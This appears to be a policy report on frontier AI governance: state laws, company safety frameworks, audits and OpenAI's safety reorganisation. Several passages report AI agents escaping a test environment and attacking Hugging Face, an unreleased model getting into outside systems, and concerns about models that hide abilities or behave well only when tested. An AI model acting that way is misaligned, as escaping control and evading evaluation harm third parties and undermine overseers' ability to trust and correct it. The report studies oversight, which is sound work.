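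Illinois kept its audits in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large developers to have a framework from January 1, 2028, and to hire an independent auditor every year from then on. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises.

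The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law and describes any material deviations. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior staff to implement them and given those staff enough power. An auditor might find, for example, that the head of compliance has a senior title but learns about launches only when the company announces them publicly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires a report like this.

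These audits should be good at catching policy-practice decoupling, such as when a framework promises a test that nobody ran. They are less suited to catching means-ends decoupling, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran the promised test without judging whether the test would detect the danger. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor has some reason to please it despite the rules on fees.

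| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty | From August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Independent checks | Risk executive outside research, assurance for the board, outside evaluators | None required | None required | Annual outside audit |
| Evidence about decisions | Account of how the company decided to proceed | Description of how reviews feed into deployment | Same, in more detail | Same as California, plus an audit of compliance |
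| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Fines for breaking one's own framework

In all three states, the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

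One company might promise to test every new model for 20 days with the safeguards off, and to hold back any model that completes more than half of a set of hacking tasks, while its rival promises to "test models as appropriate". If both rush a launch after three days of testing, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A lawyer reviewing the two documents would therefore prefer the vague one, but a researcher might prefer the precise one because it makes her 20 days of testing harder to cut short. Lawyers who write the framework without talking to researchers will see the legal risk of a precise promise more clearly than its usefulness.

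The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A fine of $1 million is unlikely to make a company delay a profitable launch or rewrite its framework. Bad publicity and the prospect of further lawsuits probably matter more.

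Companies can legally weaken their promises, but if they make a material change to their framework, the state laws require them to publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. Signatories of the EU code must also keep their frameworks state of the art and, for the main catastrophic risks, define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Vague wording such as "as appropriate" would not meet this standard. A company might still put its firm commitments in one document and its more ambitious goals in another that no regulator enforces. Anthropic's separate compliance framework would make this possible, whatever the company's reasons for having it.

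Enforceable promises can also strengthen the position of compliance staff. A compliance officer who wants a research lead to finish a test can now say that skipping it would break the law, not just a company policy that the lead's boss could waive.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore California law, by releasing a new coding model, GPT‑5.3‑Codex. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described it as the first model that the company was treating as "High" risk in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework calls for special safeguards on such models to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards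 in place before the launch.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, though it agreed that the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune reported that OpenAI had tried to clarify the rule in the system card by explaining that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk comes with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work for a long time without supervision.

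If OpenAI had always understood the rule this way, it drafted the framework badly but did not break it. If staff settled on the narrower reading because the launch was close and the safeguards weren't ready, then the "High" rating had less effect than it was supposed to have under the framework. The system card can't show which happened because it was published with the model, but emails and drafts from before the launch might. Only the attorney general can sue for such a violation under SB 53, so the Midas Project cannot use the law to obtain those documents itself.

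### Asking whether a function works

US prosecutors have a longer history of checking whether compliance documents match practice. When they decide whether to charge a company with a crime or how severely to punish it, they consider the quality of its compliance programme. The September 2024 version of the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* gives them questions about whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and power, and works in practice.

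Some of these questions are about independence, such as whether compliance staff report directly to the board and whether senior managers sit in on their meetings with directors. Others are about access, such as whether compliance staff can get the data they need for monitoring and what obstacles they face. The 2024 version also includes a question about whether a company spends much more on technology for finding business opportunities than on technology for detecting risks. An AI company could find this hard to answer well if its researchers have huge amounts of computing power while its compliance team works from spreadsheets.

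Prosecutors also ask whether the company has "stopped, modified, or further scrutinized" any deals because of compliance concerns. This is close to asking whether compliance reports are just for show, and a company that has acted on such concerns can give names and dates. The question also partly addresses Krawiec's complaint that the law rewards companies for the visible features of a compliance programme, because a company could not answer it by pointing to an ethics code or a training course.

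However, the guidance applies only when prosecutors are already investigating a possible crime, and the penalties in the state AI laws are civil. A company that breaks its own framework may therefore never be asked these questions by a prosecutor. Prosecutors who do ask them will already know that something went wrong, so they may mistake an ordinary internal disagreement for an ignored warning.

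Bank supervisors ask similar questions before anything goes wrong. Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called for "effective challenge" of these models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

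According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives if they are separate from the developers and their pay does not encourage them to approve the model. They also need the technical skill to understand the model, and enough authority and support from senior management for people to act on their findings. At an AI company, a compliance officer who reports to the board could have the right incentives but be unable to interpret a test log, while a safety researcher who understands the log might lack the authority to delay a launch.

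The supervisors accepted that separate reporting lines can support independence, but thought "actions and outcomes" were a better way to judge it. They also accepted that developers may be the best people to do some of the checking, as long as someone independent reviews their work critically. An AI company could do the same by having researchers run the difficult tests and a reviewer with her own technical staff question the results and record what changed.

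It would be harder to tell whether the arrangement worked at an AI company. If a bank's model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, the bank can compare this with the share who do, so a reviewer who rightly challenged the model can often prove it within a few years. A reviewer who doubts that an AI company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe may have no comparable evidence, and so may need more formal authority to get the same attention.

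### Liability and guarded reports

An AI company can also be sued over what it tells the public. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an incident in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its heading. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped the testing environment. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The court has not yet decided the case.

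Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. The attorney general had served the company with an investigative subpoena in September.

If the allegations about oversight are true, it would be useful to know what the testers had told the people who wrote the public assurances. Writers who have little contact with the research team may sincerely believe a false statement. SB 53 excuses false statements about catastrophic risk if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company might therefore benefit from keeping its writers poorly informed. Courts could remove this benefit by ruling that it is unreasonable to describe a test without asking the people who ran it.

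The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. It subpoenaed them for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and lead to changes in how it designs its models. Testimony could reveal more than the documents, because investigators can ask an executive which test results would have stopped a particular launch. The FTC can also change how a company organises its compliance work, as it did in its privacy order on Meta.

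US securities rules also require a company that offers shares to the public to describe the main factors that make the investment risky. An AI company could comply by warning that its models might cause serious harm and expose it to lawsuits, without explaining who inside the company can stop a release. Such a warning informs investors, but it also protects the company against later claims that it hid the danger.

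The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has punished companies for false claims about AI, though the best-known cases concern what the technology could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Delphia had told clients that it used machine learning to analyse their data for its investment decisions, but the SEC said it did not. A safety claim such as "we test every model before release" could be false in the same way. A company can avoid such liability by improving its practice or deleting the claim.

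A lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, shows how legal risk can affect internal reports too. Shareholders alleged that in 2018 Google found a bug that had exposed private data on its social network Google+ for about three years. Legal and policy staff wrote a memo warning that disclosure would attract regulators' attention, and Alphabet then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let part of the case proceed, and Alphabet later settled it for $350 million. Google had said it found no evidence that the data was misused.

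If the shareholders were right, the memo informed the executives' decision to keep quiet. It also became evidence against the company, which gives employees elsewhere another reason not to put their warnings in writing.

Confidential reporting reduces this problem somewhat. California and New York exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from their public records laws, so a company can be franker with the regulator than with its customers. But officials who receive a candid report may be able to act on it. In Illinois, a company must send a redacted copy of its audit to the attorney general, who can seek a fine for violations the audit describes. Managers who know this may tell the auditor only what the auditor asks. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, a provision meant to make companies less wary of reporting. The code does not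 offer the same reassurance to a company that admits it broke its own framework.

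## How AI companies' own documents place compliance and research

Laws on frontier AI leave companies a lot of freedom to decide who assesses risks, who approves a launch, and who checks that the process works. Companies describe their choices in safety frameworks and compliance documents. These documents show how a company has promised to organise itself, which may differ from what its staff do.

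### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI models that sabotage people's work or escape human control. Anthropic says the framework also explains how the company sorts models into tiers by capability, protects the files that make up a trained model, and responds to safety incidents.

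The Responsible Scaling Policy covers many of the same topics, but Anthropic uses it to guide its own decisions. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures against catastrophic risk, so it has "separate documents" for legal duties that go beyond the policy or differ from it. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, such as a threat to human existence, while SB 53 defines the term with specific thresholds.

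One argument for the split is that it keeps legal drafting out of the document executives use to make decisions. A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has reason to keep it vague, but researchers writing a voluntary policy can make a precise promise and change it if it turns out badly. In 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than test more thoroughly and improve their methods.

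A less sympathetic reader could say that the document a state can enforce has little influence on what the company does. California can fine Anthropic for breaking its compliance framework, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make their decisions under the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) gives this reading some support. The study, from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored an earlier version of the policy and left out the compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive.

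Before Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it had promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones went ahead, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

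Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices when competition intensified. The law's rules on changing a framework cover only the framework a company publishes under it, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is easier to drop. Anthropic did drop this promise openly, however. Stelling and colleagues note that it published extensive reasoning for the change, which other companies had not done when they revised their frameworks.

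The two readings are compatible, since a voluntary policy could be both more useful to researchers and easier to abandon. Anthropic's publications show that it separates its documents, but not that it separates its people or their information. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview covered tests under both frameworks, so at least some of the same evidence goes into both. It would help to know whether a finding under the compliance framework has ever changed a launch that the Responsible Scaling Policy would have allowed. If no such finding could change a launch, the compliance framework is performative for launch decisions, though a regulator might still learn from it.

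### How Anthropic approves a risk report

At Anthropic, colleagues of the drafters look for weaknesses in a draft risk report, and their criticism goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. After those two approve the report, the criticism goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect and remove some directors. The drafters may also revise the report in response to the criticism. Directors who receive both the report and the criticism can see which objections the drafters accepted and which they left unanswered.

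The Responsible Scaling Officer has several jobs that other industries often divide. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, makes sure it has enough resources, reviews major contracts against it, receives complaints that someone has broken it, and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer therefore does much of what a compliance function does, but also shares responsibility for launches. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the role belongs to the Three Lines Model's first line, which makes decisions, or its second, which challenges them.

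Under Anthropic's policy, the officer who approved a launch might have to judge a complaint about it, such as a researcher's claim that her team skipped a promised test. The policy partly addresses this conflict by letting staff complain anonymously, offering them at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and adding a board member as a recipient when the complaint is about the officer. The board also gets quarterly updates on all such complaints, including those the company could not substantiate. But the policy does not specify who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them or who sets their pay, so it is hard to judge how independent the officer is from the chief executive.

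The policy does require the reports to discuss decisions. In each one, Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. It must also review certain decisions it has made since the last report to use new models inside the company, and consider whether they still seem reasonable given what it has learned. A report can't change a decision that the company made two months earlier, but staff may take more care over a decision if they know they will have to defend it in public.

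Because its reports are three to six months apart, Anthropic also has rules for urgent cases. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it decides that a model already in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

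Anthropic's board normally receives a risk report after executives have approved it. But companies sometimes argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors' models are just as dangerous. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the report explicitly. Requiring outside approval here seems sensible, because the argument is convenient for executives who want to launch and depends on guesses about their rivals.

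Reviewers from outside the company can also comment on a report. They must understand dangerous-capability tests and how those tests can mislead, and they cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Their organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its success. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

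Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research to a degree Anthropic defines and has a public version that leaves out information a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The trust can also request a review at any time. Otherwise, Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside reviews and treats them as an experiment.

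The timing limits what a review can change. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The executives have usually made their decision by then. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this. For now, it usually asks trusted outsiders for informal feedback on a draft. This feedback arrives early enough to influence the executives, but it isn't subject to the same rules on independence or publication.

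Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. By design, this check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that experts wrote a risk report, colleagues criticised it and two executives signed it, without assessing whether its conclusion was right. The check therefore helps against policy-practice decoupling but does little about means-ends decoupling.

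In July 2026, Anthropic reduced access to the unredacted reports, which it had promised to show to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The company says it made the change because it is growing and some of the information is very sensitive. This is a reasonable concern, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice when a report is wrong.

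### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly than Anthropic does. Its Preparedness Framework describes how test results reach the Safety Advisory Group and what the group can do with them.

Every model the framework covers first goes through automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have a dangerous capability, and the group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has reached a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. If the model needs safeguards, the group receives a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains and what the evidence cannot show. It can then ask for more tests or recommend deployment, stronger safeguards or a more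 limited release.

The group can ask for more evidence and bring in outside experts, but it depends on reports that other staff prepare. In the first version of the framework, OpenAI had its Preparedness team run the tests and report regularly to the group. The rules on testing in the 2025 version describe the reports but don't assign them to a particular team.

The group's power is more limited. It makes recommendations, which OpenAI says it will "strive" to keep as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible. This may just discourage unnecessary work, but it could also make the group hesitate to recommend a long delay. According to passages of the framework that Stelling and colleagues quote, the company's leaders make the final decision, can accept any remaining risk, and can decide without the group. The group's members are themselves company leaders, so they may find it hard to oppose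 the executives they work for.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power. It can ask for information, review decisions and reverse them. OpenAI (2025) says the committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. To use this power well, the committee has to hear about problems before a launch, but the framework does not give it an internal auditor to find them.

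The framework also requires OpenAI to document the group's recommendations and the reasons for them. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. A researcher who thinks a model reached a threshold could check whether the group agreed. But if the leaders rejected the group's advice, she might still not know why.

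OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, relies on the same group. When OpenAI judges the remaining risk of a model acceptable, it documents a justification that draws on the group's recommendations. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI says it will not deploy the model without further safeguards that reduce the risk enough, though OpenAI itself decides what counts as acceptable.

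The two OpenAI documents set very different thresholds for harm. The legal framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would therefore meet the legal framework's threshold but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's.

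OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its legal framework also cover different risks. In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework because it did not meet the criteria for inclusion. A year later, the legal framework included harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. In it, OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This may be right because a model's influence on an election is hard to measure in a laboratory. But relying on monitoring after release also makes a finding about manipulation unlikely to affect the launch decision, even though the legal framework covers the risk.

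OpenAI's chief compliance officer and the heads of two safety teams can propose changes to the legal framework. Important changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and the board of the Irish subsidiary. OpenAI also promises continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk management follows the framework, so compliance staff can check whether the research teams follow the rules. However, OpenAI does not give the compliance officer a say in launches, and the document does not indicate that compliance staff can stop a release if the research teams break the rules.

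These arrangements may change in the coming version of the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The company did this after an unreleased model got into outside systems during an internal test, apparently in response.

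### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers describe their governance in less detail, at least in the 2025 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that could review its safety decisions, including one for trust and compliance across Google. The third version replaced the names with an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still do the same work, but the framework no longer shows whether compliance staff take part.

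Meta's framework says that a leadership team makes decisions and that outside experts will contribute where relevant. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The commitment would not apply if criminals could do the same damage with another company's model. Meta does describe in unusual detail how a catastrophe might happen, which gives its assessors something concrete to test.

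Microsoft gives named senior executives authority over risks, which fits the first line of the Three Lines Model. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, though its framework does not define the job clearly. Of the twelve companies in the study, Microsoft came closest to including internal audit, because it says its ordinary corporate procedures, "including independent internal audit", apply to the framework. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine the AI risks or only check whether staff had followed the procedures.

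xAI made its promises weaker during 2025. In February its draft framework committed the company to having outside experts attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. xAI also released its model Grok 4 in July without a system card, although it had committed to sharing test results. A change from "would" to "may" makes it harder to show that a company has broken a promise, but the company may still do the tests.

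| Company | Who assesses or advises | Who decides | Board's role | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts, with criticism from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Hears afterwards, but must approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | No audit team named; internal reviews and a yearly outside check of procedures |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, using reports from staff | Company leaders | Safety and Security Committee can delay releases and reverse decisions | None described |
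| Google DeepMind | Not named in the latest version studied | Unnamed governance body | Little or none described | General governance review, no audit team |
| Meta | Company leaders, with outside experts where relevant | A leadership team | Little or none described | None described |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer, with unclear duties | Designated senior executives | Little or none described | Mentioned, but scope unclear |
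| xAI | Few details | Vague | Little or none described | Reviews its own compliance |

The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI include documents from 2026, while those for the other four rest on the 2025 frameworks.

### What the SaferAI study measured

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered governance and how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice, 25% if it described the practice partially, and 75% if it described it thoroughly with minor gaps. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned lower marks than firm promises.

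Overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice described by any of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Governance had the largest gap between typical and best practice. The median score was 20%, while a combination of the best practices would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. For example, a company could appoint a risk officer soon, but it may have to wait for a research breakthrough to get a good test for deception.

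The companies described their decision-making much better than their internal checks on it. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%. Seven scored 0% for involving internal audit, and none scored more than 50% for having people whose job is to challenge management. Most of these companies' documents therefore describe no independent audit function that could tell the board whether research and compliance were doing their jobs.

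A company that scored 0% may still have internal auditors. Meta and Amazon both scored 0%, yet Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at publicly listed companies. These companies probably have auditors for their accounts and ordinary operations but give them no role in their AI frameworks. Extending an existing team's work to AI risk might be easier than creating a new team, though the existing team would need people who understand the models.

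High scores also need careful reading. Anthropic scored 75% for a risk executive because of its Responsible Scaling Officer, even though that person helps approve releases. It scored the same for outside audits, even though its yearly check covers only procedures. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice is good. For example, a company could commit to an audit and then choose an auditor with no knowledge of AI.

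The study also cannot show what companies do. A company with strong internal controls would score badly if its framework were short, and a company could score well while breaking most of its promises. The scores depend partly on judgement, though several researchers checked each other's work and published their reasoning. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, to write its framework, which came third. That help is still a reason to be cautious about G42's result.

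AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, but SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, by 21% to 20%. The ratings differ mainly because SaferAI looked only at frameworks, while other organisations also considered published research and system cards. Meta's higher score from SaferAI means that it wrote more specific promises about modelling risks and monitoring released models, not that its models are safer.

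Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks seem more useful for helping companies develop their own risk management than for holding them to account. A vague commitment lets researchers change a test when they find a better one, which helps in a young field. But outsiders can't check whether a company kept its promise unless it specified the test in advance. A framework may therefore inform decisions inside a company without giving the public a way to check them.

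The scores are partly out of date because they cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and none of the legal framework that OpenAI published in 2026. For example, all twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but Anthropic's newer policy lets reviewers publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic has also dropped its promise that it would pause regardless of what competitors do. A new overall score might be higher or lower, depending on how the researchers weighted each change.

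### The case for internal audit

Directors who don't work at the company full time depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett argues that internal audit would give the board a second source. A chief risk officer might report that attackers got past a model's safeguards in only 2% of attempts. The head of internal audit could then warn the directors not to rely on that figure because the testers had used an older version of the model.

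Auditors could look for several kinds of weakness in a company's tests. The company might have failed to test for a dangerous ability, or its laboratory tests might be a poor guide to how people use the model. Researchers who built a model and want to release it might also play down worrying results, perhaps without realising it. Most tests examine only what a model does, so they could miss a model that behaves well because it has worked out that it is being tested. Schuett suggests that auditors could attend researchers' meetings about results and challenge interpretations that seem biased.

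Auditors could also check whether a company takes its own framework seriously. Pausing development is expensive, so the people who would have to pause have a strong reason to decide that their safeguards are good enough. Even if a compliance officer found a signed form for every safeguard, an auditor who interviewed the engineers might learn that they had signed the forms the afternoon before the launch.

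Schuett adds that internal auditors could be a safe contact for whistleblowers. An engineer could tell them about a dangerous model without sending secrets outside the company, and they could take her concern to the board. This argument is weaker now that California requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for such reports. Still, someone has to investigate the reports, and an auditor who answers to the board may be better placed to do that than an executive who approved the launch.

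Audits also annoy busy researchers and can delay decisions. Executives can informally influence auditors who are supposed to be independent, and a weak auditor may miss serious problems. Schuett accepts all of this but thinks the benefits are greater. He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies do not cover AI companies, and the link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

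He also argues that delays can be in a company's interest, citing the roughly $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is not very convincing, because an audit of safeguards against catastrophic risk would probably not have caught those factual errors. A better argument for a delay is that the public would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe, though that gives the company itself less reason to accept the delay.

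Schuett notes that the first AI company with an internal audit function would probably get most of the good publicity. That might persuade a reluctant chief executive to set one up, but Meyer and Rowan would expect a company with that kind of motive to create an audit team for show. The directors could guard against this by asking what the auditors have changed.

### What auditors would check, and at what cost

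A company that wants internal auditors has to decide what they should examine. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of the model, the systems around it, and the people and committees that make decisions.

| Subject of the audit | A question the auditors might ask | Cost and disruption | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model really behaves? | High | Theft of the model, and new ways around its safeguards |
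| The systems around it | Would monitoring catch misuse, and would staff respond in time? | Medium | How often the model's own safeguards fail |
| Governance | Did the right people decide, with the right information? | Low | Whether the technical safeguards work |

Governance audits are the cheapest because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, and their findings stay valid for longer. They can also give false assurance. The credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it failed to fix known weaknesses in its software, which attackers exploited in 2017. An auditor who checked only the policies could have given the company a good report. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend combining governance audits with technical ones.

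Few people have the knowledge of both auditing and frontier AI that technical audits require. Traditional internal auditors know mostly about finance. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. A company could also move its safety researchers into the audit team, but they might have to assess safeguards they had recently helped design. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period, during which a former researcher would stay away from her old team's work.

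Hiring an outside firm can make an audit look more independent and get it started quickly. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. An AI company would find outsourcing harder because its material is so sensitive. An outside firm might also want to sell the company other services, which would give it a reason to be lenient.

Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which an audit chief inside the company plans the work and brings in outside specialists. The company can limit the most sensitive material to its own auditors, or to the chief alone. The specialists would then rely partly on the company's answers to their questions. Gomez and colleagues say METR worked in roughly this way when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage. METR relied mostly on the company's responses about detailed assumptions and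 did not inspect the sensitive evidence directly. This protects secrets but makes the specialists' conclusions depend on how reliable the company's answers are.

The speed of AI development also makes auditing harder. In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases, most of them finished long before the audit. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or 38% to 51% of the time between releases. Auditing every model before launch would either slow the company down or keep the auditors permanently busy.

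Auditors do not need to review every launch. An auditor at OpenAI could take the last ten releases, compare the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations with what the leaders decided, and ask about each difference. At Anthropic, an auditor could trace colleagues' criticisms of a risk report to see which led to a new test, a stronger safeguard or a delayed launch. If nothing ever changed after a warning, the auditor could ask the executives what finding would have made them stop. Both companies already promise to create or pass on most of the records needed, and much of this work would not require access to the models.

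## What insiders and outside reviewers report from AI companies

Outsiders learn how an AI company makes decisions mostly from people who have worked there and from reviewers the company has let in. OpenAI is the company with the most evidence to examine. Between July and September 2026 it reorganised its safety staff, slowed the development of one model and cancelled the launch of another. In October, the man who had led the writing of its safety reports publicly explained why he had quit.

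### OpenAI puts its safety teams under research

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in December 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the company moved one head of the team, Aleksander Mądry, to other work, and his successor later left the role.

By December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a new head, who would run tests for dangerous abilities, set risk thresholds, and decide when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The job was in the Safety Systems organisation and paid $550,000 a year plus equity. Equity matters for independence because it lets the assessor gain from a successful launch. It may also make the assessor more careful, since a serious accident would reduce the company's value.

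Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, ran the team for about five months. In July the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately.

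The new post also fits poorly with the European code of practice, under which the executive who monitors risk should not normally also run research. OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to someone else, or it may argue that its arrangement is equally effective.

TNW presented the change as part of a series. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. These teams did different jobs, and closing a research group does not necessarily remove a check on launches. Still, assessors who have seen several safety teams dissolved may worry about their own jobs when they have bad news to report.

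### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

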